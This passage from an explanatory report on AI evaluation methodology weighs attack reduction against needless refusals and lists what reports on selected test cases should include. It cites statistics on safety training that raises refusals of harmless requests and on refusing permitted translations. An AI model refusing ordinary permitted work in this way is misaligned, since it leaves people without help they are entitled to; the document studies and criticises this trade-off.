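A technique that developers tune on marginal cases can make a model handle other requests worse, and whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the mix of requests. Gupta and colleagues' training cut the success rate of attacks by 9.4 percentage points and raised the refusal rate for plainly harmless requests by 27.5 percentage points. If a successful attack and a needless refusal are equally bad, the training does more good than harm only when attacks exceed about three-quarters of requests. If a successful attack is 100 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 3%. These thresholds are only illustrative, because real attacks and harmless requests may differ from those in the tests.

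The label on a hard case may also be wrong. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% on the challenging prompts about hate, down from 94.3% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that the drop came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policy allows such translations. Training the model to refuse them would have raised its score but made it less useful to people who need to read a threatening message in another language.

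On disputed questions without a correct answer, a rise from 50% to 73% may mean only that the intervention made the model favour one side, so a report should call it a change in behaviour, not a gain.

Results on settled requests deserve at least as much attention as results on undecided ones when deciding whether to release a modified model to the public. Developers usually choose an intervention because it helps with undecided requests, so they are likely to have tested those already. Unexpected damage is more likely on settled requests, and there are so many of these that even a small change matters.

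### What to report

A reader can judge how far a result on selected cases applies to ordinary use if the report contains the following:

- The selection rule. This includes which model the evaluator screened, how many samples each item received and at what temperature, which solve rates or failures qualified, and how many items the evaluator screened and kept. The report should also confirm that the baseline figures come from new samples.
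- The result for each stratum, with the number of items tested and the stratum's share of the target population.
- The overall result, weighted by those shares, with its margin of error. If the evaluator tested nothing outside the selected cases, the report should give the excluded share and the break-even loss instead.
- The solve rates before and after the intervention. From these a reader can calculate the change in both percentage points and log-odds.
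- Gains and losses as separate counts, next to the same counts for an unchanged model. For safety training, the losses should include refusals of harmless requests. OpenAI does this in the GPT-6 Astra card, where a chart plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones.
- The setting, including the system prompt, the tools available to the model and the length of the conversations. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that every claim about a model's behaviour should also name the level of its evidence, from single responses under fixed conditions to a complete service in use.
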